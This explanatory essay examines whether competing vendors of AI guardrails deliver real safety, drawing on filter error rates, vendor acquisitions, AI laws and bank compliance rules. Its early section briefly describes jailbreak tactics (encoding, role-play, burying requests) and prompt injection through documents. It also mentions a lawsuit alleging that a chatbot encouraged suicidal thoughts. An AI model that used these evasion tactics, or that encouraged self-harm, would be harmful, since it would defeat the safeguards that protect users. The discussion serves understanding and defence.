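# Can competing vendors of AI guardrails deliver reliable safety? Evidence from product tests and from financial-crime compliance

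## How AI guardrails work, who sells them, and why banks offer a comparison

An AI guardrail, or filter, is software that checks what users send to an AI model, or what the model sends back, and blocks, flags or rewrites some of it. Companies use guardrails to keep chatbots from helping with fraud or weapons, and from leaking private data. The company that offers a chatbot to the public, the deployer, often did not build the model inside it. It rents the model from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or runs one that anyone can download. It can buy the guardrail from another company, the vendor.

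A deployer with a duty to prevent harm can show that it has bought a filter, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much harm the filter catches. If buyers mainly want something to show, competition among vendors may lower prices without improving the filtering. This outcome is usually called check-box compliance, in which a firm has the required tool but no evidence that the tool reduces harm. Banks have bought software under a similar arrangement for decades to find money launderers and sanctioned persons among their customers, so that market has a much longer record than the market for guardrails.

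### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot, and a user asks it for an email that will trick hotel guests into giving up their card numbers. The company's application first sends the message to an input filter, which scores it for each category of harm that the company has switched on, perhaps 0.93 for fraud and 0.02 for hate speech. The filter flags any message that scores above a threshold the company has chosen, so a fraud threshold of 0.80 would flag this one. Depending on its configuration, the application then either blocks the message and shows a standard notice, or lets it through and saves a copy for an employee to read. A message that scores below every threshold goes straight to the model.

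Whatever passes goes to the model, along with the deployer's standing instructions. The model may still refuse, because providers train most commercial models to turn down harmful requests. If it writes the email instead, the application sends the draft to an output filter before the user sees it. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer from IBM, which sells such tools, describes a filter for hate speech, abuse and profanity. The filter scans both the user's input and the model's output, often sentence by sentence, and either blocks a flagged passage or replaces it with a notice.

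Checking both inputs and outputs helps guard against jailbreaks, which are messages written to get round a model's refusals. A user can encode a request as seemingly random letters, wrap it in a role-play, or bury it among harmless questions. An input filter may give the disguised request a low score, but if the model replies in plain English, the reply is easier for the output filter to assess. In a related attack called prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in a web page or document that the model processes for the user, so the user may be the victim.

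NSS Labs defines runtime guardrails as controls outside the model that "enforce policy, protect data, and produce audit evidence". An auditor can see from a filter's log that a check took place, whether or not it caught anything.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters are rules, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that matches any sixteen digits in a row. Rules take almost no computing power, and anyone can work out why one was triggered. But they handle ordinary language poorly, missing misspelled words and flagging harmless uses. A list that bans "kill" will flag a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process.

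Small trained classifiers handle varied wording better than lists of banned words do. Developers train them on texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless" until their scores separate the two groups. A classifier can then give a threat a high score for harm even if it contains no banned word. Meta's Llama Guard is the standard early example. However, a classifier's scores reflect its labellers' idea of harm, and an attack unlike any of the training examples may get a low score.

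The other option is to use a general language model as a judge. The deployer writes a prompt that describes its policy and asks whether a message breaks it. The model needs no special training, and the deployer can change the policy quickly by editing the prompt. But the judge is usually a much larger model, which adds delay and cost, and an attacker can write text that tries to instruct the judge as well as the chatbot. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and found that no type was best at everything. Specialised filters matched the best general models on plainly harmful content and ran about five times as fast, while general models tended to do better on jailbreaks. A deployer can also combine the types, applying rules first and using a judge for doubtful cases.

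The deployer has to configure whichever type of guardrail it picks. Waibl and colleagues sort harmful content into eleven categories, including self-harm, privacy, cyber attacks and harm to minors, and commercial products offer similar menus. A tool for crime novelists needs a higher threshold for violence than a homework helper for children. Krantz and Jonker describe the usual trade-off, in which lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more safe content.

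Two deployers can therefore buy the same filter and get very different levels of protection. A deployer tired of complaints can raise the thresholds until the filter hardly ever fires, and still truthfully say that it uses a filter.

### The market at the end of 2026

The easiest filters to obtain are those that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer alongside the models they host in their clouds. *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), a market report from the analyst firm KuppingerCole, says that small and medium-sized businesses typically get their protection through integrated products like these. Microsoft, one of the nine vendors rated in the report, distributes a copy. Model providers also run filters of their own. The best known are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Waibl and colleagues left them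 out of their comparison because providers typically run such systems around their own models and do not offer them as separate products for others to install.

Free filters are an alternative to paid guardrails. Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. Red Hat, the software company that bought the safety-testing firm Chatterbox Labs, plans to open that firm's technology to the public over time. Deployers of free filters still have to supply the hardware, choose the settings and notice when the filter is out of date.

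Chatbots can also run on open-weight models, which makes the choice of filter more important. A company that runs such a model on its own servers does not send messages through a model provider, so it may have no provider's filter to fall back on. The model keeps any refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone with the weights can train them away. Krantz and Jonker therefore warn that users of open models take on more of the work of adding safeguards. A cloud company that hosts the model may apply its own filter. But when a company hosts the model itself, a weak filter may be the only safeguard outside the model, rather than a second layer on top of a well-guarded commercial one.

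Specialist vendors make up the rest of the market, and large security firms have been buying them quickly. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases within 18 months, at a total of more than $2 billion. The buyers' own statements bear out four of them, though not all four statements record a finished deal:

- The $650 million purchase of Protect AI closed on July 22, 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025).
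- F5 (2025) announced on September 29, 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, for which Forrester gives a price of $180 million, and launched a product named F5 AI Guardrails.
- Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera on September 16, 2025. The deal has since gone through, according to the trade notice *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*. Forrester puts the price at about $300 million.
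- CrowdStrike (2025) announced on the same day that it had signed an agreement to buy Pangea, at a price that Forrester gives as $260 million.

In the other four acquisitions on Forrester's list, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex Security. Several of the acquisition prices are approximate.

Acquisitions continued through 2026. On May 29, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes an AI gateway. A company routes all its traffic to AI models through the gateway, so it is a natural place for a filter. Fortinet bought Virtue AI, whose product also blocks malicious actions by AI agents, which are systems that operate other software as well as write text (company release in Pipeline, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*). In August, the software company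 Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI, one of the nine vendors in Care's ratings (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November, CrowdStrike disclosed plans to buy Fiddler AI, which filters prompts and outputs, and Dreadnode, which stages simulated attacks. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the price.

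Besides Anaconda, buyers from outside the security industry included OpenAI and the legal-AI company Harvey. OpenAI (2026) said in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI systems before release rather than a filter. Harvey (2026) announced in September that it had acquired Guardrails AI, whose free framework developers download more than 250,000 times a month. Harvey is a deployer, and it brought the vendor's staff in-house to work on its own agents, which is a different motive from wanting a product to show an auditor.

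Some specialists are still independent. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported one of the larger recent investments in such a company. But the market seems to be consolidating. Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, interviewed Care, who expects gateways and the model providers' own guardrails to absorb standalone detection of prompt injection. Care is also the analyst in the KuppingerCole report, so the two sources amount to one opinion, though the deals fit it.

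Consolidation changes how AI guardrail vendors compete. According to Care's report, large platform companies bundle AI security into broader contracts with existing customers, and this approach dominates sales to large enterprises. A buyer who gets a filter along with a firewall may never compare its detection rate with those of other filters. A large security company might still offer a better filter because it has more attack data and more reputation to lose, but Care warns that leadership in traditional security does not guarantee effective AI security.

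In December 2025, Care found most guardrail vendors weak on compliance, without ready-made templates or automated reports, so it isn't obvious that they were already selling mostly paperwork. They seem likely to fill that gap quickly. Fortinet already advertises "audit-ready evidence" in its release on Virtue AI, where it also quotes a forecast from the research firm Gartner that spending on tools for securing AI will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion by 2030.

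### Error rates when harm is rare

Vendors advertise near-perfect performance figures for their filters. Check Point advertised a detection rate above 98% for Lakera, with a false positive rate below 0.5%. CrowdStrike advertised "up to 99% efficacy" for Pangea, based on internal tests. Evaluating such figures requires distinguishing between several measures.

The detection rate is the share of truly harmful items that a tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Neither depends on how common harm is. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. With detection rate d, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

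precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

If 0.1% of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of about 8.7%. The table shows results for other detection and false positive rates on the same traffic.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Harmful messages missed | Precision |
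|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 980 | 4,995 | 20 | 16.4% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 50 | 48.7% |

Perfect detection barely improves precision. Precision improves mainly when the false-positive rate falls, and that rate must fall to about the base rate before even half the flags are correct. The third row uses the limits that Check Point advertised for Lakera. At this base rate, five out of six flags from a filter that only just met those limits would be wrong. A deployer can't reach the last row just by raising the threshold, because that also lowers detection. The 0.1% base rate is illustrative; at 0.01%, the first filter's precision falls below 1%.

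CrowdStrike's announcement does not define "efficacy", which makes that claim harder to use. If it meant overall accuracy, a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on this traffic.

Test sets can mislead in a similar way. For harmful requests, Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 harmful samples and 300 harmless ones, a sensible mix for measuring detection. On that mix, the first filter in the table would raise about 1,045 true flags and 3 false ones, for a precision of 99.7%. Waibl and colleagues avoid this distortion by reporting the two error rates separately. However, with only 300 harmless samples, a filter that wrongly flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, so a test of this size may not distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

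Price also matters. Waibl and colleagues compare two hypothetical filters, one that detects 95% of harmful messages at $1 per check and another that detects 90% at a tenth of a cent. Over the million messages, the first costs $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. The more expensive filter catches 50 more harmful messages, at roughly $20,000 each. Preventing some harms is worth far more than that, but the deployer may not be the one who suffers them.

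False flags also have consequences, which depend on how the deployer handles them. If the application blocks every flagged message, it refuses about one in a hundred harmless messages. If employees review the flags instead, which is the approach banks chose, they need about 365 hours at two minutes per flag to find 950 harmful messages.

### The same chain in a bank

Most countries require banks to identify their customers, refuse business with people under sanctions, and report suspected crimes to the authorities. Staff could not check every payment by hand, so banks use software, much of it from vendors. Technology that firms use to meet regulatory duties is called RegTech.

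Banks do most of the searching with two kinds of tool. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and parties to payments with official lists of sanctioned persons. Because a name can be spelled in several ways, the software scores how close each match is, and the bank sets a threshold, much as a chatbot's deployer does. Transaction monitoring searches payment records for patterns that suggest money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits, each just below the amount the bank must report.

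When a tool finds a match or a pattern, it raises an alert. An employee reviews the customer's history and either closes the alert or escalates it. If a payment does involve a sanctioned party, the bank has to stop it. If the bank suspects laundering, it sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. A supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, periodically examines the whole system. Its examiners read the bank's policies, ask how it chose its thresholds and recheck alerts that staff closed. They can order changes, and serious failures can lead to fines.

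With guardrails, as with banks' monitoring software, the buyer bears the duty, the vendor supplies the tool, and outsiders bear most of the harm of a miss. The hotel guests who lose money to the chatbot's email had no say in the choice of filter, and the victims of a trafficking ring had no say in the choice of the bank's software. Both kinds of buyer also feel false alarms much more than misses, because a false alarm immediately leads to a complaint or takes up an hour of someone's work, while a miss triggers no alert and leaves no trace in the buyer's records at the time. The comparison is weaker where a chatbot harms its own user, since the deployer may then lose a customer or face a lawsuit.

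In the interview with Zorz, Care compares AI security with the early market for bank fraud detection, where vendors sold separate pieces until buyers wanted a single system that could decide on a payment in real time. The comparison is persuasive about how products merge, but money-laundering compliance is a closer match for incentives. A bank that misses a fraudulent payment often has to refund the customer, so it takes a loss it can measure. A launderer's deposit causes no such loss and may even earn the bank a fee.

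The comparison has limits. A guardrail usually acts within a fraction of a second and with no person involved, while a bank's reviewer may spend days on a monitoring alert. Sanctions screening also uses an official list, so a tester can take a name from it, change a letter and know that the tool should raise an alert. There is no such list of harmful messages, so a test of a guardrail depends on someone's judgement of what counts as harm. In that respect guardrails are closer to transaction monitoring, where a bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was a criminal.

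## What the law asks of companies that deploy AI, and whether a bought filter satisfies it

The main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York, the United Kingdom and China neither require anyone to buy a guardrail from an outside vendor nor treat buying one as compliance. Most of them require certain companies to keep a protocol or take reasonable measures against particular harms, without specifying how much harm the measures must stop. China is the exception because it sets numerical pass marks.

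A process rule requires a firm to have a control, such as a filter or written protocol, while an outcome rule penalises harm or a measured failure of the control. A weak filter can satisfy a process rule indefinitely, so the type of rule affects what a buyer has reason to pay for. The table sorts the AI rules first and then the US bank rules, which deal with bought software much more directly.

| Rule | Who must comply | Type | Accuracy standard | Does buying a tool suffice? |
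|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Providers and some deployers | Process | None for harmful output | A filter plays no part |
| EU AI Act, ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material | Providers; deployers only for deliberate use | Mixed | Must "reliably prevent"; no figure | No, the safeguards have to work |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Process | None | Only as part of a protocol |
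| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Process | "Reasonable efforts" | Only with referrals to crisis services |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search services, including some chatbots | Process | "Proportionate" measures | Not by itself |
| China's generative-AI rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Mixed | Numerical pass marks | Only if the whole service passes |
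| New York Part 504 | State-licensed banks and money transmitters | Process | "Reasonably designed" | No, the bank must test and certify |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Process, non-binding | None | No, the bank should validate the tool |
| US third-party guidance | Banks | Process, non-binding | None | No, the bank stays responsible |
| Proposed US anti-money-laundering program rule | Banks and ten other kinds of financial institution | Process | None | No, the program must run in practice |

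### The European Union

In the EU AI Act, the term "provider" covers companies that train models and also any company that has an AI system developed and offers it under its own name. A travel company with its own branded chatbot is therefore probably the provider of that chatbot, even though it rents the model. Under the Act, a "deployer" is a company that uses an AI system in its work, whoever made it.

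For an ordinary chatbot, the Act mostly requires disclosure. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking AI-generated text, images and sound. The travel company can meet all of these duties even if its chatbot writes fraudulent emails on request.

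The Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Companies that deploy these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Providers must ensure that the system has an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, though the Act sets no number. In July 2026 the EU postponed these obligations to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The same amendment softened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

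The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also added the rule most relevant to guardrails. Since December 2, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the operative articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this and to correct misuse that it observes or learns of.

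A recital in the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation, lists possible safeguards, including "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. It does not distinguish between filters that a provider builds and filters that it buys. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Buying a filter would not by itself demonstrate that. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so an image service has a strong reason to test its filter.

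This ban is the closest the Act comes to an outcome rule, but it covers only two kinds of content and mostly doesn't restrict deployers. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the material. Accidental output doesn't break the ban, even if the deployer chose a system without the safeguards its provider should have added.

The Act's other well-known duties apply earlier in the AI supply chain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares regimes, including the EU's, that regulate AI models by the amount of computing power used to train them. All of these regimes attach duties to training, but none does so to the everyday running of a model. The paper also cites legal scholarship finding that the Act leaves accountability for harm at deployment substantially unresolved. The new ban fills a small part of that gap.

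### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in the state, must comply. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) exempts bots used only for customer service, which would include the travel company's bot.

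An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. The operator has additional duties toward users it knows to be minors, including taking "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images. A filter is an obvious way to carry out such a protocol, but the law does not mention vendors or set a detection rate. The closest it comes to a quality standard is a requirement to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which it does not define.

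From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because it rises both when a filter detects more real crises and when it sends a hotline number to people discussing a sad film. The report also does not cover the messages the filter missed.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more information than the enacted law, which omits two of its requirements. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version required regular audits by an independent third party and required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user. Those reports would have come fairly close to measuring failures. A later California Legislature analysis says that amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and that the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes.

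Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives the law some of the force of a rule about outcomes, but the plaintiff still has to show a violation. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that hardly ever works is not a protocol "for preventing" harmful content. A court would then have to decide how well a protocol must work, because the statute doesn't give a figure.

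New York's law took effect earlier, on November 5, 2025. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers sustained, personalised conversations that simulate a human relationship. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by users. New York's duty therefore centres on what users write and requires something like an input filter, while California's also covers what the chatbot writes back and so requires something like an output filter as well.

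Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the New York statute does not explain what is "reasonable", apart from referring users to crisis services. An operator could check for twenty phrases and show a hotline number whenever one appears. It is hard to tell from the text whether that would be enough. Users cannot sue under this law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Because penalties accrue daily, an operator with no protocol faces a clearer risk than one whose protocol misses half the cases.

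### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services on which users can encounter content from other users, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. It covers a chatbot if, for example, users can share their own bots with each other or the bot searches the web. As passed, the Act did not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one user. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

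Companies covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risk of illegal content and use "proportionate" systems to reduce it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. The communications regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and the law treats a company that adopts a code's recommended measures as having complied with the corresponding duty. Of all the AI rules, this one most clearly treats following a process as compliance. Buying just any filter would not qualify, because the company must adopt the measures as Ofcom describes them.

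China goes furthest in specifying results. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for the content their services produce for the public. This applies even if they use another developer's model, so a similar travel company in China would have to comply. Services able to shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their details with the authorities.

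TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out how to test a service. The company needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

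The 5% limit is unusual because it makes false alarms a compliance matter too, but it is quite loose. If a service only just met both refusal limits on the earlier example of a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, it would refuse 950 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones, for a precision of about 1.9%. Real services should do better on ordinary traffic, because the test questions that a service must answer deliberately touch on sensitive subjects. The test also measures the whole service, so a cautious model can make up for a poor filter. Much of what the Chinese rules count as harmful is political speech, so a high score is weak evidence of protection from fraud or self-harm.

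### How US bank rules treat a bought tool

Bank rules set out what a buyer must do about a tool that someone else made, which the AI statutes mostly leave out. The most specific is Part 504, a regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services in force since 2017. It requires state-licensed banks, money transmitters and check cashers to maintain a transaction-monitoring program and a sanctions filter that are "reasonably designed". They must test both from end to end, before and after installation, and document the assumptions and thresholds behind them. If a vendor supplies or tests any part, the institution also needs a process for selecting vendors.

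Every year by April 15, the board or a senior officer must certify to the department that the programs comply, so a named person must vouch for the software in writing. But Part 504 is still a process rule. It sets no minimum detection rate, and a bank does not violate it merely because it fails to catch a launderer.

Federal guidance is more explicit about vendors. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued in 2023, states that using a third party "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to obey the law. Before buying, the bank should check that the product can do the job and that the vendor's marketing describes it accurately. If the vendor won't share information the bank wants, the bank should document the gap and consider extra controls or a different vendor. The bank may rely on certificates and joint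 reviews with other banks, but it should consider whether they cover the activity it is paying for.

On September 11, 2026, the regulators proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance that they promised would move away from "process-driven approaches". Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do in performing regulated activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance still stands because the proposal is open for comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports the regulators' complaint that companies supplying banks' core systems sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt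 banks' checks. A small bank may therefore be unable to get answers from a large supplier, even when regulators explicitly expect due diligence.

Separate guidance covers models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, applies the same principles to bought models as to those built in-house. Under the guidance, a bank should have its own staff or outsiders validate the vendor's product. The bank should also understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that the product is accurate and fit for purpose. One recommended check is to compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, but banks often cannot make this comparison for money laundering.

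The 2026 guidance is weaker than this summary suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It also excludes software that applies fixed rules without any statistical theory. A monitoring tool that flags every series of cash deposits just under the reporting limit therefore probably does not count as a model, but one that learns patterns from data does. The guidance replaced both the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

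The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) agreed with critics that model guidance may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to illicit finance in a proposed rule published in April, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The rule would still require independent testing of the whole compliance program, as the statute already does, but that is a broader exercise than measuring how many launderers a vendor's product catches.

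FinCEN's proposed rule still tests process, although FinCEN presents it as a shift from technical compliance to effective results. Under the proposed definition, a program is "effective" if the institution establishes it as required and implements it "in all material respects". In an earlier consultation, FinCEN had considered also requiring the program to supply highly useful information to the authorities, a result that someone outside the bank could judge. The 2026 definition leaves that requirement out. FinCEN fairly justifies its definition on the grounds that no institution can detect every illicit transaction and that a program can be effective without doing so.

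FinCEN warns that it does not intend the proposed rule to permit "paper programs" that meet the requirements on their face without improving detection or prevention. A bank's program is not reasonably designed if the bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and it keeps treating those customers as low-risk. A monitoring system that misses large volumes of transactions could count as a failure to implement the program. The rule would not require any particular technology, so a bank would not have to buy the latest software, and buying it would not prove compliance.

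At the same time, FinCEN's proposed rule would make enforcement harder. Once a bank has properly established its program, only a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it could lead to enforcement or major supervisory action under the program rule. Bank regulators acting on FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a major supervisory action. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as a proposal in late October. BDO lists FinCEN's rule as proposed, with a comment period that closed on June 9.

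### What the AI rules leave out, and why companies buy filters anyway

An AI deployer also keeps its legal duties when it buys a filter, because the statutes place those duties on the operator or provider and make no exception for bought tools. The larger difference is that a New York bank must test its software, explain its thresholds and certify the result every year, while a companion-chatbot operator in the same state needs a protocol but has no matching duty to validate the filter behind it.

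The closest European equivalent is a provision on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute text, the provider of such a system and the supplier of any tool built into it must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This could cover guardrail vendors. But the provision does not require the provider to measure the tool's error rates, and it exempts most free open-source tools. It also does not help the buyer of a filter for an ordinary chatbot.

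When a US bank buys a guardrail for its chatbot, the third-party guidance applies, because it covers any business arrangement with another company. But the model-risk guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the chatbot and probably doesn't cover any filter that uses a language model as a judge. The Federal Reserve expects banks to set controls for such tools through their own governance. The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

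Little law requires a guardrail, so companies must have other reasons to buy one. Some want to avoid harm or embarrassment, and fear of lawsuits is another likely reason. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Such a case depends on what happened to a user and whether the company took enough care, so it works more like an outcome rule than the chatbot statutes do. OpenAI builds its own safeguards, but companies that buy theirs could face similar suits. A defendant can use a filter's logs to show that it took precautions, but plaintiffs can use the same logs to show that the company did nothing after the filter flagged a dangerous conversation.

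Ordinary deployers can also be held liable in smaller cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A filter for hate speech or fraud would have let that answer through, because nothing in it looked harmful. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue more generally in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that legal liability often comes from plausible bad advice or biased decisions, which guardrails are not built to recognise. They work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI-governance software, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the Air Canada case supports it.

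Procurement and insurance probably matter as well. A business customer can make a filter a condition of a contract, and an insurer can ask about one before it sets a premium. These terms are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how many purchases they account for or whether they mention error rates. Burt and colleagues advise legal teams to ask what evidence shows that a company's guardrails work reliably, not just whether it has them. A customer or insurer that asks only whether a company has guardrails is imposing a private process rule, which any vendor's filter would satisfy.

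## What a buyer of compliance has reason to pay for

Suppose the travel company has to choose between two filters for its chatbot, which will receive 10,000 harmful messages in a year. A cheap filter costs $10,000 and misses 30% of them, or 3,000 messages. A good filter costs $100,000 and misses 5%, or 500. If the authorities penalise only companies that have no filter at all, either product removes the risk of a penalty, and the company has no financial reason to spend the extra $90,000.

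Under an outcome rule, the expected penalty for each missed message is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the miss. The good filter prevents 2,500 misses, so it pays for itself once the expected penalty exceeds $90,000 ÷ 2,500, or $36 per miss. If the authorities discover one miss in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $3,600. If the good filter also blocks more harmless messages, and this costs the company $20,000 in lost business, the break-even penalty rises to $44 per miss and the required fine to $4,400.

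| Expected penalty per miss | Total cost, cheap filter | Total cost, good filter | Good filter plus $20,000 of lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| $20 | $70,000 | $110,000 | $130,000 |
| $36 | $118,000 | $118,000 | $138,000 |
| $44 | $142,000 | $122,000 | $142,000 |
| $100 | $310,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 |

Existing penalties can easily fall short of these amounts. Suppose courts treated every miss as a violation of California's companion-chatbot law, which they may not. With a 1% chance of a claim for the $1,000 minimum, the expected penalty would be only $10 per miss. A buyer would still have reason to choose the cheap filter unless actual damages were much larger, as they could be after a suicide.

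Smaller companies have less reason to buy the good filter. For a company with 1,000 harmful messages a year, it prevents only 250 misses, so at the same prices the break-even penalty is $360. An outcome rule could therefore lead a large deployer to upgrade but leave a small one with the cheap product, unless vendors charge by volume.

The company's break-even figure also does not depend on how much harm a message does. If the average miss cost hotel guests $200, the good filter would prevent $500,000 of harm for an extra $90,000. Under a rule that penalises only the absence of a filter, the company would still reject it, because the guests would bear that loss.

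### The case for letting vendors compete

Competition could shrink the price gap. A vendor develops a filter once and sells it to many customers, so each pays a fraction of the development cost. If competition cut the price of the good filter to $30,000, the break-even penalty would fall from $36 to $8 per miss. Waibl and colleagues' results for specialised filters suggest that a cheap filter can still be good.

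Few deployers could build a comparable product themselves. Privacy software is a precedent, since companies also buy it to meet legal duties. ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection* criticizes the practice but acknowledges that buying is often cheaper than building, which requires in-house technical expertise.

A vendor can also learn from attacks on all its customers. If someone uses a new jailbreak on a bank's chatbot, the vendor can update the filter for a travel company before anyone tries the attack there. This argument seems strong for attacks that somebody notices but is weaker for successful attacks that nobody reports. A widely used filter also gives attackers a single target to study.

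A buyer that dislikes a filter can switch to another, so vendors also have a reason to fix faults that buyers notice. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes several institutions that help when quality is uncertain. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets dissatisfied customers retaliate by not buying again. Merchants who can judge quality can profit by selecting and vouching for goods, and licences can show that a seller has reached some level of skill. A guardrail vendor could offer a guarantee by promising to pay part of a customer's losses when its filter misses an attack that it claims to stop.

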